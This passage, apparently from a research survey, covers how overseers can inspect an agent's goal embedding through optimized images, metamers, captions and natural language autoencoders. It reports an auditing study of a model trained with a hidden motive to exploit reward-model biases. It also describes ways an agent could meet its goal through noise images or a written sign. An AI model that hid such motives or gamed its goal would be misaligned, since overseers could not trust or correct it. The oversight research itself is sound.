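Brightening the whole image by 0.01 has no effect, because the positive and negative weights cancel. The gradient therefore produces a scattered pattern of tiny changes, which looks like faint noise to a person.

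Real encoders can be just as sensitive. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) altered AI-generated paintings to move their CLIP embeddings in a chosen direction. In one case, changing each pixel value by at most 5% of its range moved the embedding by 0.47, when every embedding has length 1. The painting looked almost the same. Asperti tried this on only a small selection of images, but the results were all similar.

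Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a given embedding as a region containing both interpretable pictures and noise-like patterns. An optimizer that returns one of these patterns has still matched the goal, and nothing in its objective favors pictures that a person could understand.

### How the penalty chooses the picture

Fort and Whitaker steer the search towards interpretable pictures by changing how the program builds an image. They add up layers of different resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole image to a full grid of 224 × 224:

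x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P_r)).

P_r is the layer with r × r pixels, "resize" stretches it to full size, and tanh keeps the final values between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the layers at once. In the coarse layers, each number controls a large area, so broad shapes can form quickly instead of pixel-sized speckle. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why this works so well.

Three versions of the search produced different images. Adjusting the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Using random alterations and several CLIP models at once gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a natural-looking picture. An overseer who saw only the natural-looking picture would not know that the noise-like kind of image also matched.

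Any penalty similarly affects which image the program returns. If the program maximizes f(x) − λR(x), where R is the penalty and λ its weight, then among images with the same goal score, the one with the lowest penalty ranks highest. Suppose the storeroom encoder still outputs only the shelf number when given a picture with no robot. The robot's outline adds differences between neighbouring pixels, so a total-variation penalty favours an empty floor. The overseer sees a box on shelf 3 and no robot, much as with the decoder that blurred the robot away.

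A penalty can also hide important information. CLIP responds to written words, so an optimizer may match a sentence by spelling it out in the picture. Fort and Whitaker discouraged this by adding "Optical Character Recognition" as a second target with a negative weight. This makes sense for generating attractive pictures, but an overseer would want to see the writing. If the robot's goal is the sentence "box on shelf 3", a sign with those words might score well when placed in front of the camera, which is easy to do.

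Researchers constrain the image in many ways. *SALVE* (2025) penalizes large pixel values and total variation, and shifts, rescales and rotates the image at each step. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, fixes the strength of each wave, and lets the optimizer change only how the waves line up. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. An overseer could run the search under several constraints and compare the pictures. If a robot appears under one constraint but not another, the goal probably doesn't require it.

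### Changing the encoder

Another way to get clearer pictures is to train the encoder differently. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly looks for tiny changes to an image that disturb the network most, and the network learns to resist them. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied this to CLIP's image encoder. In one version, training minimizes

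max ‖E₀(x) − E(x + δ)‖²,

where E₀ is the original encoder, E is the new one, and the maximum covers every change δ of at most 4/255 of full brightness per pixel value. The new encoder thus learns to give the altered image the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one.

Croce and colleagues then tried to recreate photographs from their embeddings, starting from noisy grey images and using no penalty to make the results look natural. They got noise with ordinary CLIP, but the adversarially trained encoder gave recognizable versions of the photographs, with roughly the right subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes small text. That encoder's embeddings contain only 640 numbers each.

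Croce and colleagues also ran the search from different starting noise. The pictures differed mainly in small shifts and left-right flips, which they regard as details that people ignore too. But a flip can matter a great deal for a robot. If the goal photograph shows a box at the left end of a shelf, its mirror image shows the box at the wrong end.

The clearer pictures come from a new encoder, so they show what a robot would accept as matching its goal only if the robot uses that encoder instead of ordinary CLIP. The two encoders may produce similar embeddings for ordinary photographs, because training keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, but they can produce completely different embeddings for noise.

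Croce and colleagues designed their encoder as a direct replacement for ordinary CLIP, so engineers could switch to it. The new encoder classifies images somewhat less accurately, but it better matches human judgments of which images look alike. In a test of which of two images is more similar to a third, it matched people's choices 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for ordinary CLIP. When an attacker could change each pixel value of the third image by up to 4/255, the match rate fell to 74.3% for the new encoder and 0.0% for ordinary CLIP.

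The new encoder also compresses an image into far fewer numbers, so the earlier counting argument still applies, and some noise may still match a goal. The experiment shows only that this particular search no longer ends in noise.

Croce and colleagues also point out that a search that averages over randomly altered copies of an image, as Kazemi and colleagues' does, is not matching the encoder's embedding of the image itself. An overseer should therefore score the finished, unaltered image with the robot's own encoder before treating it as an example of what the goal accepts.

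### Metamers that people cannot recognize

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) left out such constraints in its main experiments and tested what people could see in the resulting images. In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. A model metamer is an image that differs from a reference image but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. If the reference is a goal photograph and the chosen stage outputs the embedding, the metamer scores almost as well as the photograph.

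The researchers took 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bears, clocks and trucks. For each one they started from noise and took 24,000 steps to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A stands for the photograph's activations and A′ for the new image's. They kept an image only if it matched far better than random pairs of images do, judging by a million such pairs, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

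Metamers from the early stages of a network looked much like the original photographs. Those from later stages were harder to recognize, and at the last stages people did little better than guessing. Feather and colleagues found this decline in all ten standard networks they tested. Four encoders trained without labels showed the same decline, which matters here because many robots use such encoders.

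Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize for every network the researchers tried it on, but people still recognized late-stage metamers less well than ordinary photographs. Random changes during training didn't have the same benefit. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the researchers found no significant link between how well a network resisted attacks and how recognizable its metamers were, so an overseer would have to test the robot's own encoder rather than rely on its robustness score.

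Feather and colleagues also tried a smoothness penalty on one network. The penalty made the metamers more recognizable, though less so than adversarial training did, and tended to worsen the match. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 images from an early layer matched well enough to keep. A penalty can therefore produce a clear image that does not match the goal.

Naming a category is also easier than identifying a goal. Someone who recognizes a chair in a metamer may still not know where the chair should go, or whether its position matters.

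### Matching several networks at once

Other networks usually failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of a standard network too. Feather and colleagues conclude that many invariances are specific to one network. This suggests a way to get clearer images, which Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). Their program adjusts one image to match a photograph in several networks, switching to the next network every ten steps.

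Metamers made with groups of three or four convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters, were recognizable even when they came from late layers. Networks not used to make these late-layer metamers labeled about 42% of them correctly on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks rather than human participants, so their result is weaker evidence about what an overseer would see.

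The method also failed for some groups. Ordinary vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image from the start, produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognizable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often mislabelled them, so a natural appearance doesn't guarantee that different networks will agree about what an image shows.

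For a goal embedding, matching several encoders has a serious drawback. It finds only images that all the encoders accept, but the robot uses just one of them. The method therefore avoids images that the robot's encoder accepts and another rejects, which are the ones the robot's user is least likely to expect.

Engineers could instead build several encoders into the robot, each with its own goal embedding made from the same photograph, and have the robot use the lowest of their scores. An observation would then count as a match only if it scored high enough on every encoder. This would rule out inputs that falsely match on just one encoder, but the storeroom door would still be missing.

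### A different route through the network

An optimized image can look right even when the network computes its score in an unusual way. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Inception-V1, a network that classifies photographs. They compared the activations that real photographs caused in every layer with those caused by images optimized for the network's final units, each of which stands for one class.

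They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class had a similarity of 1 on average, and two of different classes had a similarity of 0. If the network processed an optimized cat image like a cat photograph, the image's similarity to cat photographs should have been close to 1 in every layer. In the first two thirds of the layers it was roughly 0, so the optimized image resembled cat photographs no more than photographs of airplanes or pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

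Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images don't explain how a network processes natural ones. An optimized image still belongs to the set of inputs that a goal accepts, since that depends only on its final score. But their conclusion weakens any inference from the optimized image to camera images. An optimized image that clearly shows a box on a shelf may score well because of fine patterns rather than the box, so a photograph of a similar box might score badly.

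An overseer could run the same check on a goal by comparing the optimized image's activations, layer by layer, with those of recorded frames that the goal accepts. Low similarity would be a reason to distrust the image, but high similarity would not prove it reliable, because passing is necessary but not sufficient, as Geirhos and colleagues say of their own test.

Their check covered one network and one way of making the images, and newer methods might do better. Their theorems would apply even to a perfect search for the best input, which would still leave the scores of other inputs open. They also showed that people can make a network's optimized images misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary images. They recommend using such images to explore a network rather than to confirm a belief about it.

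### Images that no camera would record

Optimization's main advantage is that it can find inputs that no dataset contains. When the storeroom log had a gap, retrieval could show the box on shelf 3 only with the robot beside it. An optimizer doesn't use the log, so it could produce a picture of the box on shelf 3 with the robot on square 88, or of something nobody had thought to record.

The disadvantage is that many of these inputs could never occur. The accepted set A(g, t) consists of world states, so an image is evidence about it only if some state would make the camera produce that image. No arrangement of boxes, shelves and robots looks like coloured noise. A noise image with a perfect score reveals a weakness in the encoder, but it doesn't by itself show that any state belongs to the accepted set.

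Whether the weakness matters depends on what the agent can do. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* searches over arm movements and can't set pixels one by one. A software agent that observes a computer screen may be able to display almost any image, so it could meet the goal by displaying the noise. A robot with a printer or a monitor falls between these two cases.

Recognizable pictures need checking too. The overseer can set up the scene that an optimized picture shows and score a photograph of it. If the picture scores well and the photograph doesn't, the picture's score probably came from details that a person can't see.

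This check makes optimization useful even when its pictures are unreliable, because a misleading picture wastes only the time needed to test it. But the check can't reveal what the search misses. The optimizer stops at a local maximum and its penalties favour some pictures over others, so a hundred runs that never show a blocked exit are poor evidence that the goal excludes blocked exits.

An overseer with a simulator could avoid impossible images by optimizing the scene instead of the pixels. The program would move the robot and the boxes, render each scene and keep the changes that raised the score. Every result would be a state the simulator could build. But the program could vary only what the simulator's designers had included, so it might miss a high-scoring scene they hadn't thought of, such as one with a sign that reads "box on shelf 3".

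## Describing an embedding in words

A sentence can describe a whole set of states, while a picture of a goal shows only one observation. "Box on shelf 3" is true of all 200 states that the storeroom goal accepts, and of no others. But "Robot beside shelf 3" describes the wrong set, because it is false of most accepted states and true of many that the goal rejects. A useful caption has to describe the same set that the goal accepts, and none of the usual ways of producing captions checks this directly.

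### Choosing or building a sentence

If the goal embedding g is CLIP's embedding of a photograph, an overseer can embed a list of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder and pick the one with the highest cosine similarity to g. This takes little compute, but it compares each sentence only with g, not with the accepted set. For a photograph of the storeroom, the closest sentence on the list might be "the inside of a warehouse", which is true of all 2,000 states.

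A program can also build a sentence word by word. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, did this to find text prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture. Their program starts with the vocabulary word closest to the picture's embedding. A language model then suggests ways to continue, and the program keeps the partial sentences with the highest values of

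P_CLIP(I | T) × P_LM(T)^α.

The first factor measures how well the text T matches the image I according to CLIP. The second is the language model's probability for the text, and α sets its weight. Earlier methods without the second factor often returned strings of mostly unrelated words.

The language model makes the text readable, but it also biases it toward ordinary statements. Suppose that α = 0.5, and that a sentence mentioning a blocked fire exit matches the picture four times as well as "a box on a shelf" but is 100 times less probable as English. Its relative value is 4 × √(1/100) = 0.4, which is below 1, so the program chooses the bland sentence. Kim and colleagues found a mild trade-off of this kind on a set of everyday photographs. With prompts of 32 tokens, the basic version of their method produced text closer to human captions than an earlier method did (0.84 versus 0.78, where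 1 is a perfect match), but the images generated from it were slightly less like the originals (0.67 versus 0.69). An overseer looking for hazards should probably choose a low α and accept clumsy English.

### Recovering the sentence behind a goal

Sometimes a goal began as a sentence, but the overseer has only the vector. A program can then search for text whose embedding matches that vector, much as an optimizer searches for a matching image. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues tried this in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) on 100 photo captions with three sizes of CLIP. They started from random tokens and used gradients to find replacements that raised the cosine similarity to the caption's embedding.

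They compared ordinary text encoders with adversarially trained ones, which had learned to map a caption with one altered character to the original encoder's embedding of the correct caption. The ranges below cover the three sizes.

| | Ordinary encoders | Adversarially trained encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the caption's embedding | 0.86–0.94 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Share of the caption's words recovered, in any order | 34–44% | 46–55% |
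| BLEU, which also rewards correct word order (maximum 100) | 6–9 | 12–14 |

Text recovered from even the better encoders contained only about half of the caption's words, usually in the wrong order. One caption described a clean kitchen with white, open windows. The text recovered from an adversarially trained encoder included "clean and white kitchen with windows", which moves the colour from the windows to the kitchen and leaves out "open".

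Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the scrambling may reflect CLIP's known tendency to treat a sentence as a bag of words, which could also make a robot mix up the small box and the large crate. But the search may have stopped before finding the right word order, so the low BLEU scores don't prove that the embeddings lose it. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, so the same image's score against them can differ by up to 0.32, and that difference could reflect word order.

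Perfectly recovering the user's sentence from g would show what the user typed, but not which images match g, and the agent compares g with images. For example, Kazemi and colleagues' optimizer found explicit images for the embedding of "a beautiful landscape", and recovering that phrase from the embedding would not have revealed them.

### Natural language autoencoders

Many goal embeddings, including those of *V-JEPA 2*, have no matching text encoder, so describing them in words requires training a model to write text from the vector. One approach is to train it on vectors whose contents are already known. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limits training to cases where researchers already have the answer.

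They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and their method reads the activations inside such a model. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs ĥ, its estimate of h. Training reduces the average of

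‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with h as the target. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. Training therefore favors descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true.

The reconstruction can improve even as the verbalizer's description becomes garbled, which happened in some early runs. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a preparatory stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and both parts of the NLA were trained on these guesses. A penalty during the main training also helped keep the descriptions readable.

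They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The preparatory stage typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

An FVE of 0.7 would be a loose fit for a goal embedding, because the typical error is √0.3, or about 55%, of an activation's typical distance from the average. If a goal embedding were rebuilt from a description with an error this large, the rebuilt vector might not reach the goal's own threshold.

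### What the descriptions have revealed

NLAs have helped researchers find things they were not looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

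Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports the results of an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's trainers had given it fictional documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and had taught it to exploit those biases. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to work out the common cause of the model's odd habits. Agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

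The result depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. When the agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, the NLA did not help, because a search for "reward model" found the fictional documents almost immediately.

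### False statements

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For example, when a model had read a couplet about a man and a carrot, an NLA reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details.

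The false claims are often close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention. In the storeroom, a similar error would be "box on shelf 5", which has the right theme but would make the caption useless.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that help separate true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description worsens the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, though the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. True claims also recur more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An overseer with a single goal vector has no neighbouring tokens to compare. They could describe the embeddings of several similar photographs instead, but nobody has tested whether repeated claims are more likely to be true there.

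Anthropic's interpretability team reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that it already uses such tools as the basis for monitors on deployed models (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Reading the vector or guessing

A fluent description could come from the vector, from the guesses used to start training, or from what the describing model already knows. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the influence of the starting guesses. It trains natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and changes only the guesses Claude wrote for the preparatory stage.

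When the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every guess, the verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the main training removed it within 100 of about 780 steps. Praise of Carthage worked into the guesses took longer to disappear, and 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps. The main training therefore removes material that doesn't help with reconstruction.

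The main training did not remove falsehoods. The researchers next asked Claude to write false statements related to each text, and started an NLA from these. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an NLA that started from honest guesses, but another Claude model that checked its claims against the texts rated only 0.7% of them as true. For the NLA that started from honest guesses, the share rated true fell from 21% before the main training to 7.6% after it.

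False text may rebuild a vector so well because a few true words supply most of the information. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached 0.67. Another possibility is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor learns what they stand for. If the verbalizer always wrote "shelf 5" when the box was on shelf 3, the reconstructor could rebuild the right vector every time, but a person reading the description would look at the wrong shelf.

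Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information is not in the exact wording. But this doesn't rule out a consistent falsehood, because a false detail such as "shelf 5" is still false after translation.

The critique is limited to one small model and a small training set. Even its honestly started NLA made far fewer true claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61, so a higher FVE does not mean a truer description. Larger models may start with better guesses and keep more of them.

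It is harder to tell whether the descriptions convey more than the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on most of their standard tests. In their auditing test, the hidden motive appeared in the descriptions even though the NLA's training text did not include the fictional documents. This seems to be stronger evidence, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model and inherited its knowledge. The descriptions may therefore reflect that inherited knowledge of reward models rather than information found in the activation.

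The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. In one experiment, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the reconstructor connects words to directions that affect the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since a person could have written both versions without looking at the activation.

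In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood audited two released NLAs and found that their descriptions can name an influence on a model but don't indicate whether it changed the outcome. A caption of a goal embedding could have the same gap, mentioning the lighting without indicating whether it affects the score.

All of these experiments read the activations of language models, and none described an agent's goal. In an NLA for a robot's image encoder, the verbalizer couldn't start as a copy of the encoder, because the encoder can't write. The training objective would also fit poorly. Reconstruction favours a description that identifies one vector, so if the embedding contained the robot's square, the best description would include it, but a caption of the accepted set should omit the square whenever the threshold allows any square.

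### A two-sided test

Goal embeddings have one advantage over language-model activations. Nobody can directly observe what a language model believes, but anyone with the encoder and the scoring formula can check whether a goal accepts a given picture. An overseer can use this to test a caption from any source:

1. Choose a threshold, and turn the caption into a rule that a person or an image-reading model can apply without seeing the scores.
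2. Collect or render pictures that fit the caption, varying everything it leaves out.
3. Collect pictures that don't fit it, including near misses.
4. Score all the pictures and count the accepted ones in each group.

The caption is missing a requirement if the goal rejects pictures that fit the caption, and it has an extra requirement if the goal accepts pictures that don't fit. In the storeroom, an overseer can try all 1,000 distinct images at a threshold of 0. Suppose five squares count as beside shelf 3.

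| Caption | Images that fit | Accepted among them | Images that don't fit | Accepted among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on shelf 3 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Robot beside shelf 3 | 50 | 5 | 950 | 95 |
| Box on shelf 3 and robot beside it | 5 | 5 | 995 | 95 |
| Box on any shelf | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | – |

"Box on shelf 3" passes. "Robot beside shelf 3" fails because the goal rejects 45 of the 50 images that fit the caption and accepts 95 that don't. It still matched every top result from the log in which the box was on shelf 3 only when the robot stood next to it. The longer caption in the third row would pass any test that used only images that fit it, because the goal accepts all five.

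Adding the two sides together would hide these failures. "Robot beside shelf 3" gives the right answer for 86% of the 1,000 images, largely because the goal rejects most of them. A caption that fitted no image would be right for 90%.

A caption can also pass at one threshold and fail at another. At a threshold of −1, the goal also accepts the neighbouring shelves, so the caption has to be "box on shelf 2, 3 or 4".

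A real encoder has too many possible input pictures to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the overseer chooses. Random pictures that don't fit the caption are often so unlike the goal that they score badly whatever the caption says. Near misses are more informative, such as a picture of the large box on the small crate when the caption has the small box on the large crate. The result also depends on who judges whether a picture fits the caption, because people may disagree about whether a robot two squares away is "beside" the shelf.

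We can't use pictures to test claims about things the camera doesn't see, but we can test them by reasoning. For example, the description "box on shelf 3 and door shut" must be too narrow, because the goal also accepts the 100 states with the door open.

### When the goal is a sentence

If the user gives the goal in words, as in GenRL, the overseer already has a caption but still has to check whether the agent's encoder matches it to the states a person would take it to describe.

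In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a robot planner that works this way. It uses an existing model trained to find videos that match a piece of text. For each candidate movement, a world model predicts how this video model would represent the next few seconds of video. A frozen part of the video model turns each prediction into a vector, and turns the instruction and the current camera image into the goal embedding g. The robot makes the movement whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to g. The world model itself was trained without language.

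In a simulated test of 288 tasks with new instructions and pictures, the planner had to choose among 12 movements to put the right cube on the right picture. Some tasks required general knowledge, such as recognizing a company from a description. The planner completed 87% of the tasks. Ten robot models trained on the same demonstrations to go directly from instructions and images to movements averaged 22%. On a real arm, the planner completed 55 of 60 separate picking and placing tasks, including "pick up the tool used to clean shoes".

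Li and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the predicted futures with the true ones, so that errors in prediction could not affect the result. Only the video model changed:

| Video model that embeds the instruction and the futures | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 93% |
| WeMM-Embedding, 9 billion parameters | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion parameters | 33% |
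| Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style model | 0% |

A person would read the instructions the same way in every row, but the robot's choices changed completely. An overseer with a readable goal therefore knows what the user asked for, but still has to find out which futures the encoder scores highly.

The phrasing and the camera position also affected success. In the 288-task test, giving the planner separate instructions for picking up and putting down raised its success rate from 73% to 87%. In a different simulated scene, a robot told to pick up "the yellow object" chose the banana in all five trials with one camera and in none with a camera on the opposite side, from which the banana looked small and shadowed. The wrong object scored only 0.002 higher in cosine similarity. Averaging the scores from the two cameras corrected the mistake.

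As in Barbeau and colleagues' agent, g also changes with the scene, so an overseer who has tested "put the box on shelf 3" in one storeroom would need to test it again in another.

The success rates also give little information about the accepted set as a whole. Li and colleagues rank the candidate movements and never apply a threshold, so a success shows only that a suitable movement scored higher than the alternatives. Suppose two plans put the box on shelf 3, and one of them ends with the robot on square 88, in front of the fire exit. The instruction is equally true of both. But the encoder scores the whole clip, and will probably give one plan a slightly higher score because of how the scene looks. If that plan blocks the exit, the robot will choose it, and nobody could have predicted this from the instruction.

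## How well people predict a network from examples

Researchers have shown people examples of what a network responds to and measured how well they can then predict its responses. Most of these experiments test single units in networks that classify photographs, but the same method would work for a goal score. The questions in these experiments are mostly easier than those an overseer has to answer.

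### Choosing between two extremes

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict the responses of units in Inception V1. On each trial, participants saw nine images that made a unit respond strongly and nine that made it respond weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and picked the one they expected to produce the stronger response. Random guessing would be right half the time.

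The ten participants were right in 92 ± 2% of trials when the examples were photographs, and in 82 ± 4% when they were synthetic images optimized to excite the unit. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that synthetic images may have helped less because the network processes them differently from photographs in most of its layers.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew this type of network. It also varied the number of examples, and accuracy fell to 73 ± 4% for photographs and 64 ± 5% for synthetic images when participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. This condition is the closest to viewing a decoded goal, because a decoder usually gives an overseer one picture. If participants either knew the answer or flipped a coin, a score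 of 73% would mean they knew it 46% of the time.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People can match similar pictures without knowing which part of a picture matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict how a change to an image would affect a unit's response. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited the unit and covered part of each with a square patch. In one copy, they placed the patch where it reduced the unit's response most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

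The study had 323 crowdworkers, and each saw only one type of example. Those who saw synthetic images were right 68 ± 4% of the time, compared with 60 ± 3% for those who saw no examples. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with photographs, blurred photographs, and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

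Participants could beat chance without examples because some parts of a photograph are obviously more important than others. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63% accuracy, so the examples added only a few points over this simple rule. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects, which suggests that small effects are harder to predict.

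### States near the threshold

An overseer rarely needs help to tell the best match for a goal from the worst. The difficult states are those just above or below the threshold.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with 767 units from nine networks and over 1,900 crowdworkers. When the examples were photographs, the crowdworkers chose correctly about 80% of the time, and neither larger networks nor more training data improved their accuracy.

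The researchers then made the task harder for two networks, one of them trained with CLIP's method. They kept the same examples but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. An image at that level still excites the unit more than 99% of images do, but accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. The researchers also tried the 95th and 85th percentiles with photographs, and accuracy fell further. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme images.

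If a goal accepted the top tenth of the images in a log, its threshold would be at the 90th percentile, within the range where participants struggled. The overseer's task would also be harder, because the overseer would have to separate two images with nearly the same score, while participants had to choose between a high-scoring image and a low-scoring one.

A viewer can also score well while missing one kind of accepted state entirely. Suppose that 95% of the images a goal accepts show the box on shelf 3, and the other 5% show a sign that reads "box on shelf 3". Every image in the readout shows the box. A tester pairs a random accepted image with a rejected one and asks the viewer which one the goal accepts. A viewer who always recognizes the box, and guesses when the accepted image shows the sign, will be right 97.5% of the time. If the tester uses only the highest-scoring images, and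 those all show the box, the viewer will be right every time.

A choice between two images also doesn't show where the viewer thinks the threshold is. Someone who correctly ranks shelf 3 above shelf 4, and shelf 4 above shelf 5, may still not know which of them the goal accepts.

### Newer networks and misplaced confidence

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that asking people to choose between two photographs overstates what they learn from the strongly activating examples. The researchers replaced those examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which conveyed almost nothing about what strongly activates it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could reject the photograph that looked like the weak examples without knowing what the unit responded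 to.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants saw examples of a feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal space, and heat maps of where it responded. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers.

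On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median click score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, 79.7 for CLIP and 71 for DINOv2. DINOv2 is the general-purpose encoder that often matched the wrong arm positions in Xie and colleagues' robot videos. Participants were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other network's, yet its click scores were the lowest and different people's descriptions agreed least.

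An overseer's feeling that a readout makes sense is therefore poor evidence that they understand the goal. Clarity ratings are also poor evidence, because they don't test whether anyone can predict the network. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of generated images conveyed a shared meaning. Such ratings can help researchers choose between image generators.

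Colin and colleagues also found that features were easier to understand when they responded to a small area of the image. A goal score that compares whole scenes may therefore be harder to understand, though the finding comes from only six networks and none of the features was a goal.

### Software in place of viewers

Experiments with people are too expensive to repeat for every unit or goal. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed simulating them on a computer instead. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel did this in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), using DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images would look to a person.

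Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the strong and weak examples, q⁺ and q⁻ for the two new photographs, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between q and the images in E. The predicted chance of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))]),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to human results. The chance is high when q⁺ looks more like the strong examples and q⁻ looks more like the weak ones.

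A unit's average p had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Noise in the human data limits any method to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to choose units that people should find very easy or very hard, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Testing that many units with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have less predictable units.

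The close match suggests that people do this task largely by judging which pictures look alike. If so, they will probably do badly on accepted states that look nothing like the readout, such as the sign in place of the box.

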